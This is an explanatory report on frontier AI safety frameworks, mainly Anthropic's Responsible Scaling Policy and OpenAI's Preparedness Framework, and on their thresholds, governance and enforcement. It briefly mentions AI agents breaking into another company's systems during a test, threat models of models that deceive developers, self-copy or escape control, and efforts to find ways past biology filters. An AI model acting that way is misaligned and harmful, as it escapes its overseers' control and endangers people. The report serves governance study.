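# Responsible AI development frameworks and long-term societal impact: what they require and how they are enforced

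## What a development framework is and what can make it binding

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds AI models explains how it will look for severe dangers in them, what protections it will put in place, and when it would delay or stop work. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Companies give these documents different titles, such as responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, or frontier safety framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic.

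These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own a "voluntary framework". Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since written frameworks into law, so the same framework can now carry legal duties in some places but not others.

### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, METR argued that a developer should state what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable until the protections improve.

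METR's main example was biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would need to make sure that no user could get such help and that no one could steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that could not stop users from getting this help should not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough to protect them.

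A promise of this kind is now known as an if-then commitment. The term comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* used the idea as a model for a treaty between states. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, gave the fullest account in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if they are not ready.

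Part of the attraction was political, because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same promise. The second group thinks it will require little beyond some testing. METR wrote that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks, and after readers complained, it added that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue past its own limits if rivals were racing ahead and the developer had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

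### The parts of a framework

Every framework starts from threat models, which are plausible ways an AI model could lead to serious harm. The most common ones concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies add mass persuasion, models that copy themselves across servers, or models that deceive their developers. The company uses these threat models to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or make a new decision. METR counted how many of the twelve policies had each of the remaining parts.

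| Part | What the company settles in it | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of ability that triggers stronger protection | 9 |
| Tests | How to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Tests | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Safeguards | Security of the model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards | Limits on what users can get from a model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting | When to hold back a release | 9 |
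| Conditions for halting | When to stop development | 8 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Rules for revision | How and when the policy changes | 12 |

The counts are from December 2025, and the row on stopping development is already out of date because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The counts also show only whether a document has a passage on a topic. All twelve companies have something on accountability, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' documents against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score for governance was 20%.

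### From a test result to a release

This invented case shows how the parts fit together when a company called Larkfield has a new model ready. Italics mark where Larkfield relies on its own judgment.

Larkfield's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model could give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. *Larkfield chose this danger and decides how much help counts as substantial.* Nobody can test for this directly without making a weapon, so the staff use substitute tests, starting with a written exam on laboratory troubleshooting. Human specialists average 60% on it, and *Larkfield has set its alert line at 50%* to leave a buffer. *The staff also choose how hard to try to get the model's best performance*, which matters because a half-hearted test can make the model look less capable than it is. The model scores 57%, which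 is above the alert line.

The alert leads to a trial in which sixty volunteers without laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure, half with the model and half with only a search engine. Twelve of the thirty with the model succeed, compared with seven of the thirty without it. The groups are small enough that luck could explain the gap. The safety team must decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. It concludes that it cannot rule this out and treats the threshold as crossed.

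Larkfield adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions and moves the model's weights to more secure servers. Outside testers attack the filter for two weeks and find one way past it, which engineers then block. *Larkfield itself decides whether the repaired filter is good enough.* The chief executive reads the reports and notes that a rival already sells a similar model with weaker filters, so the marginal risk (the danger Larkfield's release adds to what already exists) looks small. *She accepts the remaining risk* and releases the model.

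Nobody at Larkfield has cheated. But with the same numbers, a more cautious company could have waited six months, and a bolder one could have called the trial inconclusive and skipped the filter. Each could say that it had followed its framework.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Stelling and colleagues found that in most frameworks the company's executives have the final say.

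### Three kinds of long-term impact

Larkfield's framework covers one kind of disaster. "Long-term societal impact" is much broader, and a framework that handles a weapons threat well may not address the rest at all.

One kind of risk is sudden catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling attack on infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes control and does vast damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the extreme version "decisive" risk, meaning an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Thresholds and tests suit this kind of risk because the event has a clear before and after, and a model would often need some identifiable ability to cause it.

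Another kind is an irreversible shift of power to a few people or to AI systems themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, describes AI concentrating power and resources in the groups that own or control the strongest systems. Power could also shift to AI systems without any of them rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Labour earns about 60% of American national income, and a government that depends on taxes from workers has reason to keep them content. If AI does the work and taxes come from AI profits, that reason weakens, and voting, striking or boycotting may no longer be enough to restore it.

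The argument depends on AI replacing human work almost everywhere, and on repeated attempts at correction failing. On the second point, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why courts, elections and other remedies would stop working. That seems the right test. It also means an outsider would have to watch how well the remedies work as much as what the models can do.

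The remaining kind is slow harm spread across many people. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives the example of false and misleading content produced in bulk, with continuing effects on public debate and trust. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, add disruption of the labour market and risks to human autonomy. No single incident is a catastrophe, and many of these harms are reversible if someone notices in time. But in what Kasirzadeh calls the "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. This is a hypothesis about how harms interact, with no past case to check it against, but it is a reason not to treat slow harms as minor.

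If-then commitments are poorly suited to these harms. There is no obvious test score, for example, at which a model begins to erode public trust. Karnofsky conceded in the Carnegie Endowment piece that where a risk builds up over many small incidents, it may be better to watch for trouble and react than to decide on a response in advance.

### Routes by which a framework can bind

A framework has no force of its own. Someone has to be able to hold the company to it, and there are six main routes:

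- Internal governance works through people inside the company: a board that can overrule executives, a risk officer, staff who can report a breach without fear of dismissal.
- Publicity works through embarrassment. A company that has published a standard looks bad when it falls short, in front of customers, recruits and its own employees.
- External review brings in an outside organisation to assess the company's claims, usually with access to non-public evidence. In early 2026, for example, METR assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).
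- Pledges to governments, such as the one that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, turn a private plan into a promise to a state. They carry political weight and usually no penalty.
- Statutes written for AI can require a framework and punish a breach of it. California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.
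- General law, such as consumer protection, negligence and the rules on what companies tell investors, applies to AI developers as it does to anyone else. A framework may then become evidence of what a company promised or knew.

The routes to making a framework binding often work in combination. A reviewer normally cannot stop a release, so a bad review takes effect through the board, the press or a regulator.

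### Precision, visibility and cost

However a framework is made binding, the value of a company's promise depends on whether the promise is precise, whether outsiders can tell if the company kept it, and whether breaking it has consequences.

A framework can define its risk thresholds precisely, at least on paper. In his weapons example, Karnofsky suggested a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10%. These numbers are debatable, but they give people something specific to dispute. Companies mostly prefer words such as "severe" and "acceptable", and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Companies can also weaken their wording over time. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August its text read "we may notify". Meta's threshold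 applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so the same model could pass or fail depending on what Meta's rivals have released.

There is a serious case for loose wording. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that AI changes too fast for anyone to write good rigid rules years ahead, and that a bad rule diverts effort from better safety work. He also acknowledged the concern that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning. The two concerns are compatible. Flexibility is worth more when there are grounds to trust the company, and a flexible policy cannot itself provide those grounds.

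Some promises are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report on time, but hardly anyone outside it can see whether its servers would resist a foreign intelligence service, or how hard its staff tried to draw out a dangerous ability from a model. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardised external audits of compliance with frameworks. Even the audits companies promise can be narrow. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored provided for roughly yearly outside reviews of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether its safeguards worked. Stelling and colleagues' scores have a similar limit, since they graded documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise.

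A company can usually rewrite a promise it dislikes instead of breaking it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision can be a sign of learning, but it also means that an outsider must check which version was in force on the day of a decision and whether the company explained the change.

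Higher penalties are not a simple solution to this. A law that fines a company for violating its own framework gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer, unless the law also specifies what the framework must contain. Penalties can also distort testing. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, and Karnofsky recalled "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but he concluded that the automatic pause should be removed. Someone who trusted the company less could use the same evidence to argue for keeping the pause and having an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

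## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if safety work fell behind. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, leaves that decision to the company's leaders in most circumstances and calls for them to explain it publicly. Some of the change came through small technical revisions and the rest through a complete rewrite in February 2026, which set off a dispute over whether a company should make such promises at all.

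### The safety levels and the promise to stop

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered models with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could repeat some facts about biological weapons but offered little that a search engine did not. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed an early ability to act on its own. Each level had its own rules on security and use. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be like.

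The levels mattered because Anthropic promised not to keep scaling if its safeguards were not ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history, quotes the key line, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaces the safeguards. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is more direct. It opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

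To address the levels it had left undefined, Anthropic also promised to work out how to recognise an ASL-4 model before it built an ASL-3 one, so that it would always know where the next threshold was.

### The 2023 debate over risk management

Critics questioned from the start whether the policy was risk management. Siméon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued in October 2023 that Anthropic had skipped the first step, deciding how much risk to accept. In established practice, such as the ISO 31000 standard, an organisation sets that limit, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and then picks controls that bring the risk under the limit. Campos said Anthropic had gone straight to abilities and controls and used words like "substantially" instead of probabilities, so readers could not tell what chance of catastrophe the company found tolerable. He wanted a plainer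 name for such documents, such as "voluntary safety commitments".

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies the same month as the most realistic route to a pause. He argued that few companies or governments would agree to stop AI development immediately and indefinitely, but more might agree to stop under stated conditions and with a stated way to resume, particularly while those conditions still seemed far off. His case depended on the stopping conditions remaining in place until a model met them. Campos had complained that the policies were imprecise, and Anthropic's later experience partly supports him, because the company found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds.

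### Looser rules in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced a test without amending the policy. Some tests left out standard techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that none of the shortfalls had created much risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and a more flexible policy.

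Version 2.0, in October 2024, provided the flexibility. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what changed:

- The longest interval between full rounds of tests went from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well.
- A written argument that a model was far enough from a threshold replaced tests fixed in advance.
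- Two numerical rules went, one on how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities and one on a sixfold safety margin. Staff were to match the effort that a real attacker would make.
- The safeguards for ASL-3 became goals to reach instead of specific measures to install.

Anthropic also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and new procedures for internal criticism and outside advice. The policy became broader but less precise. An outsider could, at least in principle, have checked the old numbers, but could only form an opinion about the new arguments.

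In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance because, it said, dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. The same revision still did part of that work by adding a threshold for models that could help a state weapons programme. Anthropic also promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.2, released on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's filters, and that few employees could carry out a theft.

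Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month. Its stated reasons for both changes are sensible enough, but the timing is harder to defend because in each case the company relaxed a requirement within weeks of having to meet it.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the policy's upper thresholds. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy.

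In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic described what the old policy had achieved. It had given staff a deadline for building filters against dangerous biological content, because a launch depended on them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers had drawn on the idea.

Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments into acting, but the tests were too ambiguous for that. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still unclear, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished. Meanwhile, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

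The higher levels would also be hard to meet in practice. RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, has ranked security standards for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers on a top-priority mission, and RAND considered it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but wrote that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy.

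### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Version 3 of the policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks every frontier developer should take. Version 3.4 has four thresholds and lists both kinds of measure for each.

| What the AI system can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
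|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on the threat | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's second-highest level |
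| Sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on it | Report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Security research, logs of critical development work, alignment tests and external review | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

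Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its industry-wide recommendations for the thresholds on known weapons and on sabotage. It gives no such expectation for the other two thresholds. The recommendations also don't specify who decides whether an argument is strong. Anthropic would like independent bodies or regulators to judge every developer's arguments, but until they do, each company judges its own.

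To reduce the risk of power shifting to a few people, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate top-level research, a developer should be able to stop its own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round its rules on internal use. Few company documents raise the possibility that the chief executive is the threat. Anthropic has not bound itself to this recommendation. Its most similar plan for itself is to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

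The policy covers little long-term societal impact beyond "catastrophic risk", which Anthropic uses to mean things like existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal effects, and legal duties in a separate compliance document.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic moved many of its concrete plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. It calls them goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. Anthropic hopes that public dates will get busy departments to cooperate. It promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

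The version of the Roadmap that Anthropic published on 19 October 2026 shows how this has gone. The dates below are the first ones the company set.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done; Anthropic later moved one follow-up deadline from May to September |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Done; no follow-up goal |
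| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly met |
| Find flaws in its biology filters better than paid outsiders can | 1 January 2027 | Done early |
| Investigate attacks without human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Log and analyse all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

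The work on biology filters is the clearest success. Anthropic pays members of the public who find ways past its filters, and it wanted an automated system that could do better. It compared the system with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of filter. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months.

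Anthropic had less success with its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company had planned to check samples of training data against the constitution and to search thoroughly for flaws in its own arguments that the models were safe. It tried the data checks but stopped running them routinely after they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be more useful.

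This might have been a breach under a binding policy, but here Anthropic only recorded it in a log. Outsiders can still see the gap because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of old goals. It also shows that a planned prototype of a highly secure research environment was to include physical security controls. Anthropic gave these controls little attention in favour of other work, then reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. Readers can compare the entries and judge the results more strictly than Anthropic did, at least for the parts it has not redacted.

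### Risk reports and the marginal-risk rule

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier reports considered. For each threat, Anthropic sets out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. If it finds that a new internal model is significantly riskier in these ways than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. It does not have to wait for that analysis before using the model.

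The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and any decision to go ahead. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

A stricter procedure applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is low. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Under this rule, the chief executive of Larkfield, the invented company in the previous section, could not have accepted the risk on her own. But whether the argument played a major role is a question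 of interpretation, and the policy gives such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise make the final decision.

The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic has given outsiders access even when the policy did not require it, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers part of the August 2026 report.

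Anthropic's staff are another check, because they can compare the public version of a report with the full one. The company weakened this check in July 2026. It had previously shared complete reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 people, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, puts the workforce at about 5,300, so 200 people would be under 4%. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is too sensitive to share widely in a fast-growing company.

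### When Anthropic still has to delay

Version 3 kept some of the policy's obligations to delay. Appendix A describes three situations involving competitors and requires a delay in two of them.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
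- **All competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so. It need not delay.

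Suppose that Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and that two of the rivals have excellent protections while the third has poor ones. The appendix does not require Anthropic to wait, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The third company's poor protections are enough to release Anthropic from its duty to match the other two. Anthropic was worried about roughly this situation when it rewrote the policy. However, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, and version 3.1 made clear that it remained free to pause.

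Even the two remaining duties depend on information that competitors have strong reasons to keep secret. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little to tell whether a scenario applies.

These conditions became relevant in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated research threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. Anthropic may therefore soon have a model that is highly capable by its own definition, even though it has not yet released one. A duty to delay would still require clear evidence of a lead, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI as recently as the third quarter.

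### Enforcement inside the company

The Responsible Scaling Officer handles much of the daily enforcement, which includes approving decisions on models, reviewing major contracts, interpreting the policy and receiving reports of violations. This is a lot of responsibility for one company employee, so Anthropic also lets staff raise concerns without going through the officer. They can report a suspected violation anonymously and can choose to send it to another executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among those who can receive it. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

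Anthropic must investigate each report, protect the person who made it, and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

The yearly outside review still covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, such as sending every report to the right people on time, and not whether the reports were right.

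The policy calls for "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for a confirmed breach, but it sets no penalty and gives no outsider the right to demand one. Anthropic can also change the policy if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

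### The Trust and the founders' votes

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of this system furthest from management. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. It created the Trust to give them a reason to do so. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

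Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust a larger role in the policy. The Trust can request an external review of a risk report, approves the choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings. But it cannot veto changes to the policy, so trustees who dislike a revision have to act through the directors they elect. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

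It has been unclear for years how secure these powers are. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to a provision that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders could not tell how large that majority must be. The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026, four of them for the Trust to fill, and one of those four was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie.

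Later that month Anthropic filed for a stock market listing with a new structure of five share classes. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one class is for sale. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use that share. The Trust keeps a share that elects a majority of the board.

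That majority depends on a seventh director whom the Trust cannot appoint alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. A listed company normally needs independent directors on that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and that Anthropic is using the exemption to seat its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee whose consent the Trust needs.

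Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to take charge only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety body.

The arrangement protects the policy from investors who might want Anthropic to drop costly safety work, because the public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. It offers much less protection if the founders themselves want to loosen the policy, so for now enforcement depends mainly on their judgment.

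### The dispute over version 3

The case for the rewrite starts from the fact that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. If Anthropic stopped development because its safeguards were not good enough, and its rivals continued with worse ones, dangerous models would arrive at about the same time anyway. Anthropic would fall behind, losing much of its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence other companies, and the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky also opposed an automatic pause.

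Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument also assumes that a pause would not change what anyone else does. The company's evidence is that ambiguous test results did not prompt governments to act, but a leading developer halting work would be a much stronger signal. Every developer can also reason this way about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. METR's 2023 escape clause treated competition as an emergency that a company had to report to the authorities, whereas Version 3 makes it part of the normal reasoning, with the marginal-risk rule as a milder form of disclosure.

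Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that nobody can know every red line in advance, but finds it a bad sign that Anthropic could not name any. He sees almost no meaningful commitment left on releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and "they decide what is a good argument". He also thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* supports the point about reliance with the account of one longtime critic, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

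Karnofsky anticipated this complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to think otherwise. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but it is a weaker answer to people who joined the company or defended it because they thought the promise was firm, especially if its employees had told them so.

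The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 among the signs that Anthropic was drifting from its mission. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and support for California's SB 53. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial. They are good evidence that the current leaders will sometimes give up money or speed for safety without being required to. But they can't show what the leaders would do when they didn't want to make a sacrifice, which is the situation a binding promise is meant for. Amodei now wants rules on pace that apply to everyone, and argues for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

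*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a position between the two camps. GovAI values the Roadmap and the risk reports for what they reveal, but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep in practice. It worries most that other developers could cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adopting similar roadmaps and reports.

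## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. The framework sets out which dangerous abilities OpenAI tests its models for, what protections a model needs before release, and when the company must stop developing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and a new model reached the framework's highest level of danger.

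### Tracked abilities and thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

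The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the one that mattered in 2026. A model crosses it by meeting either of these conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

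The other thresholds, and what OpenAI requires at High, are as follows.

| Area | High | Safeguards required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Security controls, plus protection against misuse before release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
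| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment | See above |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

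Cybersecurity is the only area in which reaching the High threshold triggers protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it.

In every area, reaching Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. Its appendix gives example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

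### Who decides

Before a release, staff run automated tests with alert scores set in advance. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might get around the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, which can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a report on how it could cause severe harm, what safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains.

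The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without consulting them, since version 2 of the framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires a second executive to approve the equivalent decision.

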